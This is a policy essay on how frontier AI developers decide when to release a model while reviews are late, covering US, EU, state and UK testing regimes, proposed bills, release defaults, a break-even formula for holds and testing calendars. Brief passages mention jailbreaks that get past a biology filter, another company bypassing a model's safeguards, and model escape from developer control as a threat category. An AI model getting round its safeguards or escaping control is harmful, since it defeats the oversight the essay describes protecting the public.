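A developer may also have a separate agreement with the government's civilian testers. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until autumn 2026, and some bills and articles still use the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main federal contact for testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its remit is therefore wider than the executive order's, so CAISSI may still be testing a model that the NSA has no interest in.

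In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The announcement describes the purpose as sharing information and driving "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to hold a release. An individual agreement may still contain a promise about timing, which a developer could break by launching before an agreed test window closes, even though it needs no permit to launch.

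Transformer points out that nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to act on the center's findings. In June, for example, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the model offline, but the test results had little influence on that decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people with access to the president.

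The center's funding and leadership problems make a late answer fairly likely. It had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its safety assessments, so a developer cannot count on a public report to show that a test took place.

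CAISI's place in the government is changing too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, a change that a White House official blamed on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press later described staff as informally reporting to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps money. A launch team's contact from last spring may no longer be the person who can say whether a test is finished. A company with an agreement should ask the government to name a deputy contact and should name one itself.

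### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

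The accord adds no government approval step or new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reproduces passages of the accord in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under those passages, the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". The auditor's opinion therefore concerns a company's system of controls, which could pass even if a particular model were unfit for release. The accord also requires companies to fix the issues that auditors find, but it does not tie the fixes to a launch date. The signatories have not promised to delay a release if the auditor's report is late.

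Under the accord, the companies have committed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Hashim and colleagues attribute the December date to the Super Intelligence Force, a federal group that Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group has also told AI companies to report incidents. A company planning a launch for early 2027 may have a new auditor and a new committee whose powers over releases nobody has defined. Before the first disputed report arrives, the company should settle whether either can stop a launch.

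### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties around release, but it too leaves the initial release decision to the developer. The Act applies extra obligations to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires the Commission's consent before release.

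A developer can show that it meets the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty. They may release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, so the release cannot go ahead without that determination. The company makes the determination itself, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, does not have to agree first.

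The AI Office gets a Model Report, in which the developer describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the European market. A signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The extension applies only to the report, so the developer must still finish the assessment and judge the remaining risk acceptable before release. It would be unwise to launch without an interim report and only then ask whether the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith.

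The Code also makes an exception for when outside evaluators are unavailable. Signatories normally need a qualified independent evaluator to test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. If a signatory searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified, it may go ahead without the external test. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that starts looking a week before launch could not claim this exception in good faith. The exception also does not cover the late biology report in the invented example, because that developer found an evaluator, who has not finished. If the report was the required external evaluation, releasing the model in Europe without it would probably fall short of the Code.

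The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Evaluators can get access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can require a developer to comply or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, it may open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments.

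The Commission keeps these powers to intervene even if it stays silent. A model does not become cleared after a set time following delivery of the Model Report, so a developer that hears nothing for two months knows only that the Commission has not acted yet.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far it involved outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use. The office does not approve releases, so a developer that has published and filed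 what the law requires does not have to wait for a response.

SB 53 also affects sign-offs inside the company, because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If that framework requires a named officer's approval and the company releases without it, the company may break state law as well as its own policy. The law does not specify which approvals a framework should require, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with. A company can also change its approval rule, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The company could therefore release a model before the public learns that it loosened the rule for that release.

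New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to bind a launch in December 2026. Like California's law, it relies on published safety policies and incident reports, but it allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 is the third state measure that a national launch plan has to account for. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, reportedly wants states including these three to adopt similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard. Similar laws can still have different deadlines, so a compliance team should take the Illinois dates and duties from SB 315 itself instead of reusing its California checklist.

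Congress could also override some of these duties. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI oversight, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A revised version would keep state laws that give the public more protection, according to a summary the bill's Democratic sponsor issued on 19 November.

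### The United Kingdom

The UK relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Transformer, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it cannot block a launch by withholding a report. But it is better placed to finish one than CAISI, its American counterpart. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts the budget gap at about eightfold. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

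That record is a reason to wait for AISI even without a duty to do so. If an institute often finds flaws that the developer missed, a developer that launches before the institute reports gives up a fair chance of learning about one in time to fix it. The same reasoning applies to the government testers in the invented example. The developer may legally launch on Tuesday, subject to whatever it promised in the testing agreement. But it should not describe the testers' silence as a clean result, because they have not reported yet.

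### Proposals to require consent

Several proposals in Congress would change this position in the United States, but none was law in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare three that would create a new Commerce Department regulator able to block dangerous models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, which would give the reviewing role to the NSA. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports a sixth proposal, which would require AI companies to obtain federal charters. "Inferred" marks an effect that follows from the kind of power a proposal creates.

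| Proposal | Status | Government's role | If the government does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November 2026 | The NSA evaluates a model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more; release generally depends on adopting its recommendations | Release may go ahead once the time runs out |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Licensing: approval before each advanced model's release | No release (inferred) |
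| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Embedded government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Depends on whether the final text makes release wait for the tests |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Revision announced in November 2026 | Power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Release can proceed (inferred) |
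| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Release can proceed (inferred) |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline, not introduced | Federal approval before release of high-risk systems | No release (inferred) |

The American AI Security Act is the most useful of these for a launch planner because it specifies what happens if a government review is late, which the executive order leaves open. A developer would have to submit its model to the NSA, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, but could release the model if the NSA did not finish its review in time. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is plausible for cyber weapons,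 where much of the relevant knowledge is classified. His bill would nevertheless allow release without a government finding if the NSA fell behind, which seems most likely with an unusually capable model that takes longer to understand.

Some of the proposals also apply to training. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's model capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would probably not cover a brand-new model. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system that an operator offers to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model that hasn't been sold yet has no revenue. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach that preceded the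 bill began in an internal test at OpenAI, with an unreleased model.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but a bill still needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says an AI bill could probably get them. The president's veto is a bigger obstacle, because Trump opposes binding AI regulation and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed early in 2027, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

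## Choosing what silence will mean

The American AI Security Act would set in law what happens if a reviewer runs out of time, but few developers have a rule for this in their own reviews. A developer can fail closed (hold the release), fail open (release without the sign-off), treat silence as approval after a deadline, or leave the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. For the public release of a frontier model, the best default is to fail closed and set a date on which an unanswered request passes to a named senior person, who must then decide and sign. The other options can suit approval steps where a mistake would be small or easy to undo, and urgent safety fixes need nearly the opposite rule.

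### Failing closed

Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning suggests that failing closed exposes lost approvals. It also gives the people who want a launch a reason to care whether the reviewers have enough staff. If a model can't ship without a biology report, the product team will soon argue for a larger biology budget.

The main objection to failing closed is that a slow reviewer can block a release, even unintentionally if they are overworked. OpenAI's clause on filibusters is meant to prevent such blocking inside the company. Government review raises the same concern. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting of frontier models before release but warns that new models appear every few months, whereas agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

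Holding a model indefinitely gives a slow reviewer a veto. To limit the hold without counting silence as consent, a company can send the request to someone more senior when the deadline passes. That person may release the model, extend the hold or cancel the launch. A release still needs a signature from someone accountable for it.

### Failing open

Developers change their products constantly, and most changes are harmless. If a safety team has to approve every one, its members will start to skim, even when a change is risky. If silence counts as approval (failing open), they can spend their time on the few changes that worry them. Anyone who wants to stop a change also has to object openly, because withholding a signature won't block it.

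Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers that would apply this default to the federal government. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a model could stay available unless a federal judge in Washington suspended it at the Commerce Department's request. The judge could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. Sexton objects to a similar gap in the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. That bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers, but it doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

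When a release process fails open, the absence of an objection proves very little if nobody was required to review the model. The model launches whether the reviewer has found nothing or has not started. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who identified an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to go to court. This process may be quick enough for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights are public.

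### Deemed approval after a deadline

A deadline protects a developer from a reviewer who can stop a release without explaining why. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that government security review of frontier models is reasonable in principle, but wants a maximum period and "a default to release at expiration". To restrict the model for longer, the government would have to invoke a defined legal power and state its reasons. The reviewer would also have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as conditional release or a fixed delay to gather evidence, and justify the choice in writing. In her view, the two-week restriction on GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the government's review period started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when the period ended.

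Third Way's proposal is less definite. Sexton wants any determination to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible. Blocks and clearances would presumably both lapse unless the reviewer renewed them, so a developer might have to justify keeping an old model on the market. Sexton doesn't specify what should happen if a determination expires before the reviewer makes a new one. De Mooy's default would favor the developer in that case. A legislature that adopted the phrase "time-bound" would still need to choose a default.

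Deemed approval rewards anyone who can keep the reviewer short of time or staff. Sexton puts the federal testing center's budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press figure, and wants at least $100 million a year. If Congress adopted a deadline without the money, more models would reach the public unreviewed, and developers would have a reason to lobby against the center's budget. The American AI Security Act has this weakness. It would allow the NSA only one extension per review, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If five developers submitted models in the same month, the agency would apparently have no more time for each than if only one had.

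Inside a company the incentive is more direct, because the executives who want the launch usually also decide how many people work on safety. They can delay a review without intending any harm, by leaving a vacancy open or by delivering the final version of the model on a Thursday when the review is due on Monday.

Rules about when the clock runs can limit this. A developer's deadline for the reviewer should start only when the reviewer has the final model and all the evidence, and it should pause while the reviewer is waiting for something from the developer. It also matters who decides that the clock has started. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that never became law, would have given a new federal office 90 days for a review, counted from the day the office accepted the developer's notice. An overloaded office could have gained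 time by accepting notices slowly, so a slow reviewer could still have blocked a release.

### Deciding case by case

No rule can anticipate every reason for a late review. One evaluator may have finished nine of ten tests and lost a day to a broken machine, while another has stopped answering email. Someone who decides on the day can take such differences into account.

That person also decides under pressure to launch. Customers are waiting, the company has announced a date, and colleagues have worked toward it for months. A delay will certainly cause problems that are visible by the end of the week, while the model may never cause harm. The decision also affects later ones. If one model ships without its biology report and nothing goes wrong, the next evaluator's deadline will seem less important, even though the company may only have been lucky.

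The American government's conduct in June 2026 is a warning about this approach. According to Sexton, the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline did not follow a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, yet the government responded to it very differently, and he asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic. A comparison of two models is weak evidence of that, but without a stated rule, neither developers nor the public can tell whether a decision was based on safety or on a grudge. De Mooy says more generally that discretion depends on relationships. This is probably true inside companies too, where a reviewer on good terms with the chief executive may find it easier to get another week.

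### A break-even rule for the length of a hold

If a company does set a limit on its holds, it needs some way to choose the number of days. A simple rule is to keep holding while

c · d < p · q · (1 − r) · L

The left side is the loss from waiting, where c is the loss from each day of delay, including lost revenue and lost benefits to users, and d is the number of further days the review needs.

The right side is the harm that the developer can expect to avoid by waiting. L is the total harm if a serious defect reaches users and the developer never withdraws the model, and p is the chance that the model has such a defect. The rule includes q, the chance that the pending review would find the defect and the developer would then fix it, because waiting for a review that would miss the defect gains nothing. The developer could still prevent a share r of the harm by withdrawing the model after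 release, so the rule multiplies by 1 − r to leave that share out.

In the invented example of the late biology report, suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance (p = 0.02) of a serious defect that would cause $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If the evaluator has a 70% chance of catching the defect in time for a fix (q = 0.7), the review could remove $70 million of that. Withdrawing the model after release would prevent half the harm anyway (r = 0.5), so waiting is worth $35 million. If each day of delay costs $3 million, waiting breaks even at about 12 days ($35 million / $3 million).

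The company should therefore hold the model if the evaluator needs another week, because that delay would cost only $21 million. A month's delay would cost about $90 million, so on these figures alone the company would do better to release. If the company plans to publish the weights, withdrawal would prevent nothing (r = 0), so waiting is worth the full $70 million and the break-even point is about 23 days.

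The four days the report is already late do not count toward d, because the company can't get them back by launching. But this means an evaluator who asks for one more week, every week, would pass the test each time. To prevent this, the company can also limit the total length of the hold. Once that limit is reached, the senior person decides.

A rule that blocks release until the sign-off arrives needs a penalty larger than what the developer would lose by waiting. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they complied with a federal evaluation program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A developer that loses $3 million for each day of delay would save $2 million a day by breaking that law and paying the minimum fine.

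### Lateness as evidence

The 2% estimate in the example dates from before the report was due. The company now also knows that the report is late, which may mean the evaluator has found something worrying.

Suppose reviews run late 60% of the time when the model has a serious defect and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 models, 20 have a serious defect, and 12 of their reviews are late. Of the other 980 reviews, 196 are late. A late review therefore raises p, the probability of a serious defect, from 2% to about 5.8% (12 of 208). That makes waiting worth about $101 million and moves the break-even point from about 12 days to about 34.

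A launch team should become more patient as a delay grows, at least at first, though it is likely to become less patient. Based on the same figures, if the report had arrived on time, the chance of a defect would have been about 1% before anyone opened it.

The company should ask why the report is late before it applies this adjustment. If the evaluator had the flu, or the developer delivered the model a week late, the delay is not evidence about the model and p stays at 2%. Lateness could even lower p, since an evaluator may need very little time to write up a glaring defect. A company that keeps records of its past reviews can check whether the ones that found problems took longer.

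The following table shows how the break-even point moves when one or two of the inputs change and the rest stay the same.

| Case | Changed input | Value of waiting | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | $35 million | About 12 days |
| Open weights | r = 0 | $70 million | About 23 days |
| Late report counts as evidence | p = 5.8% | $101 million | About 34 days |
| Late report and open weights | p = 5.8%, r = 0 | $202 million | About 67 days |
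| Delay costs ten times as much | c = $30 million | $35 million | About 1 day |
| Much greater harm | L = $200 billion | $1.4 billion | About 467 days |

### Where the rule fails

The last row is plausible, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-even point of 467 days means, in practice, that the company should wait for the review however long it takes. But 2% may be far too high an estimate of the chance of such a disaster. If the chance is one in 10,000, the break-even point falls to about two days. Nobody has the data to choose between those two probabilities for a new model, so for the worst harms the result depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely they are.

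Another problem is that the developer pays for the delay, while outsiders bear most of the harm. Suppose lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer 5% of the $5 billion. If it enters only that $250 million as L, the break-even point falls from 12 days to about half a day. L has to include the harm to everyone, but a company under pressure has a reason to leave some of it out. The competitor clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic offer a respectable justification, because a developer can argue that a rival's model would cause part of the harm anyway. The rule also requires putting a dollar value on deaths, and it treats a small chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a certain, moderate loss, which many people would reject.

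The greatest danger is probably that people will choose figures to suit the launch. Suppose the launch team changes three estimates: the chance of a defect from 2% to 1%, the share of harm that withdrawal would prevent from 50% to 80%, and the daily cost of delay from $3 million to $5 million. None of these changes would look outrageous in a meeting, but together they cut the break-even point from about 12 days to less than a day and a half.

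The rule can also let a company justify a quick release by understaffing its own reviewers. If the biology team is so short of staff that it has only a 10% chance of catching a defect, waiting for its report is worth $5 million and the break-even point is under two days. The company should instead use the q of an adequate review, and treat any shortfall as a reason to find another reviewer.

For these reasons, a company should fix the default and the maximum hold before it sets a launch date. Nobody knows then which review will be late, so there is less to gain from adjusting the numbers. The safety team can estimate p and q, and the finance department can estimate c. Someone with no stake in the launch should estimate r and L. An executive who later wants a shorter hold should have to identify which figure has changed and what new evidence changed it. The calculation will still be rough,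 but these steps will make it harder to manipulate.

### Drug and merger clocks

American law has two well-established reviews, one for drug trials and one for mergers, in which the applicant may go ahead if the regulator stays silent. In both, other protections make that silence easier to accept.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first file an application with the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency gives permission earlier or imposes a clinical hold, which is an order that stops the trial. Nobody may give the drug to a human subject before the application takes effect, but after the 30 days, the company doesn't need to wait for a reply from the FDA.

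This is tolerable partly because a trial normally exposes a limited number of people, who have agreed to take part. Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains that the company also needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that examines the ethics of research on people. The FDA can also stop a trial that is already under way, and being able to do so quickly makes a short initial review less dangerous. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* describes the procedures for clinical holds as tailored to a process that gives reviewers little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue.

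The default changes when these protections are weaker. For trials with an exception from the informed consent requirement, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* requires the FDA's written authorization before the trial begins. The FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days, but if it doesn't, the trial has to wait.

Selling a drug to the public also requires a positive decision. Under *21 CFR 312*, a drug with an investigational new drug application in effect is exempt from the usual requirement of approval before marketing, but only so that the company can run trials. If the FDA misses its target date for deciding on approval, the drug remains unapproved.

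Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days from a complete filing. If neither agency acts in that time, the companies may close the deal, even though no official has endorsed it. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) notes that the period ends automatically at 11:59 p.m. on the thirtieth day and that the companies get no formal notice of clearance. An AI developer whose reviewer misses a deadline should likewise record that the deadline passed, rather than that the reviewer approved.

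The merger reviewers have several ways to avoid being rushed. The waiting period does not start until the filing is complete, so the companies can't use it up while they withhold documents. The agency can extend the period by requesting more information. The companies then have to comply substantially with the request and typically wait another 30 days. They can also give the reviewers more time by withdrawing the filing and submitting it again, which the FTC has a procedure for allowing without another fee. But if the agency still objects when the time runs out, it has to persuade a court to stop the deal. The harm from a bad merger, mostly higher prices, tends to build up over months or years, which leaves some time for a late challenge.

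Even so, too many filings can overwhelm this system. The law firm Freshfields describes a form letter from the FTC to companies whose waiting period was about to expire. In it, the FTC warned that its investigation "remains open and ongoing" and that companies closing their deal before it ended would do so "at their own risk". The FTC blamed a "tidal wave" of filings that strained its capacity to investigate before the legal deadlines. In effect, it was asking companies not to treat its silence as approval. The letter did not stop them from closing, and a merger is much harder to undo than to prevent.

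A limited preview of an AI model resembles a drug trial in that the users are few, they have agreed to test an unfinished product, and the developer can cut off their access within minutes. A developer could reasonably let a preview begin after one outside reviewer misses a deadline, provided that its own safety lead has explicitly approved the preview, much as an ethics board must approve a trial. This would not be reasonable if a few users could do great damage quickly, as they might with a model that finds new ways to break into computer networks.

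A public release is more like selling the drug, or testing it on people without their consent, because most of the people a cyberattack or biological weapon would hurt never agreed to take the risk. It should therefore require explicit approval, especially if the model's weights are open.

### Changes that reduce risk

An urgent safety fix needs a different default because the danger is already present. Suppose users have found a way to get dangerous instructions from a public model, and engineers have built a filter that blocks this method, but the reviewer who approves filter changes is away. If the company treats the missing sign-off as a refusal, users can keep getting those instructions until the reviewer returns.

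The break-even rule gives the same answer if c includes the harm that continues each day without the fix. Suppose that harm costs $10 million a day, again an invented figure, and the filter has a 5% chance of causing a serious fault that would cost $50 million. With q at 0.7 and r at 0.5 as before, a review of the filter is worth $875,000. That justifies a delay of about two hours, while a three-day delay would cost $30 million. The company should install the filter now and have the reviewer examine it afterwards.

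People should be able to stop a dangerous activity without waiting for others to agree. When the FDA was writing its rules on clinical holds, one commenter wanted most holds to have no effect until the company had exhausted its appeals. According to the FDA, even that commenter conceded that a hold might need to take effect immediately if it protected the safety and rights of the people in a trial. Similarly, an AI developer could let any one of several named people restrict or withdraw a model without approval, but require approval before anyone restores access.

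Rules for ordinary releases can delay urgent fixes. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would require a new NSA review before a developer deployed a substantially modified model. Retraining a model to fix a flaw could count as a substantial modification. MeriTalk mentions no exception for urgent fixes. If the bill has no such exception, it could leave a known flaw in place for 30 days or longer, and lawmakers should add one.

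Launch teams might use such an exception to pass off ordinary releases as safety fixes. A new model may be safer than the old one in some respects, but it also brings capabilities that nobody has reviewed. The exception should cover only changes that take something away, such as switching off a feature, tightening a filter or returning to an earlier version that passed review. A change that loosens one safeguard to tighten another, or that arrives with a new capability, should go through the normal sign-off. The developer should set a date for the later review and undo the change if the reviewer rejects it, unless undoing it would bring back the original danger.

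Restrictions can do harm too. De Mooy points out that customers had no warning when Anthropic's models went offline for nineteen days in June, and that universities, health systems and banks now depend on models like these. A hospital that loses a system mid-shift may face a more immediate danger than the one the withdrawal prevents. Whoever has authority to withdraw a model should know who depends on it and consider whether a narrower restriction, such as blocking one type of request, would be enough.

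## Planning the calendar so that the review can finish

A rule about silence takes effect after a deadline that the developer usually sets. If executives pick a launch date before anyone has planned the tests, reviewers get whatever time is left, and an on-time sign-off may already be impossible weeks before it is due. A developer can avoid much of this by listing the steps required before release, estimating how long each takes, and counting back to the day the final model must be ready.

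### Counting back from the release

The table shows such a schedule for a new frontier model, in working days before release. The 20 days for outside evaluators follow the EU's Code of Practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods (European Commission, 2025). The other durations are invented, and a developer should replace them with figures from its own past launches.

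| Days before release | Step | What it needs | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | Reserve for one fix and retest | Engineers and testers who have kept the time free | Nothing |
| 20 to 16 | Deliberation and decision | A complete report; reviewers and an executive who are available | Nothing |
| 25 to 21 | Final report | All the test results | Staff can draft parts of it while tests run |
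| 40 to 31 | Safeguard tests | The model with the filters and settings that users will get | Capability tests |
| 45 to 26 | Outside evaluators' tests | A version with few safeguards, background information, computing power | The company's own tests |
| 45 to 36 | The company's own dangerous-capability tests | The same version, and specialists in each risk | Outside evaluators' tests |
| 46 | Final version frozen | An end to training | Nothing |

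The freeze comes first because every later result applies to one version of the model. After the freeze, nobody should change the model without working out which tests to repeat.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says a typical review assesses both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. The capability assessment normally comes first, but a developer that expects its model to cross a threshold can build the safeguards in advance and run many of the tests in parallel. This is possible because capability testers need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, while safeguard testers need the version that users will get. Under the Code, safeguard testers should attack that version, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its restrictions) or by training it further to remove those restrictions.

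Deliberation is harder to run in parallel with other work. Reviewers who start on partial results may have to start again if the last result is bad, and they also need time to ask questions and get answers.

Some work has to happen before day 46. Evaluators need contracts and secure accounts, and they may want an earlier version of the model to build new tests on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers appoint a liaison for each evaluation and follow common standards, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating terms. It also suggests that more basic access may be suitable for a minor update. The calendar can be shorter too, since a small update with no new abilities hardly needs nine weeks.

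A review required before internal use needs its own schedule. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put an alignment evaluation before internal use that could block the model from being used. Scripps News reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. The calendar should also include legal filing dates.

### One failed safeguard test

Suppose on day 31, the last day of the safeguard tests, testers find a jailbreak that gets past the biology filter. Engineers need seven days to fix the filter (days 30 to 24). The testers then repeat the full ten-day test (days 23 to 14), because a filter adjusted to stop one attack may let another through. Staff take five days to revise the report (days 13 to 9), and the reviewers take five to decide (days 8 to 4). This leaves three days to spare before the planned release.

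The fix and the retest take 17 days but use only 12 of the 15 reserve days, because the outside evaluators are still working during the first five. If the developer had scheduled the safeguard tests ten days later, the same failure would have delayed the release by seven working days. The tests most likely to fail should therefore run early.

Without the reserve, the company would have planned its release for what is now day 15. After the failed test, it would have had to choose between launching 12 working days late and skipping the retest. When a release date is already public, somebody will probably argue that the fix was minor enough to skip the retest.

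If every test goes well, a company that has not announced a release date can release the model as soon as the reviewers have signed, so it need not waste the three-week reserve. A company that has announced a date can judge the reserve by the same break-even rule as a hold.

The example assumes that engineers can fix the filter without changing the model. If they have to retrain the model, the capability results may no longer apply. In the worst case, the outside evaluators need another 20 days, and the release is seven working days late even with the reserve. The developer could save that time by using a filter instead of retraining, but only if the filter works well enough.

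### Reports of shortened testing

The best-documented case of a launch date rushing a safety review is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which the Washington Post reported in July 2024 in a story republished by the Sun Journal. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, and three anonymous sources said members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through them.

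OpenAI disputed part of this. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough time for them, though the timing was "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it. Many employees had expected the model to pass, and the story does not identify a danger that the tests missed. The story is good evidence that the launch date determined the length of the review, but it gives little reason to think the result was wrong.

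The team had also prepared well for a tight schedule. Weeks ahead, it rehearsed the process and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A fallback like this lets a company keep its launch date without releasing an unreviewed model, as long as it hasn't promised customers something only the new version can do.

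OpenAI committed to allowing more time. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testing time had fallen from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributes the claim to eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some of the new testing windows were shorter than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

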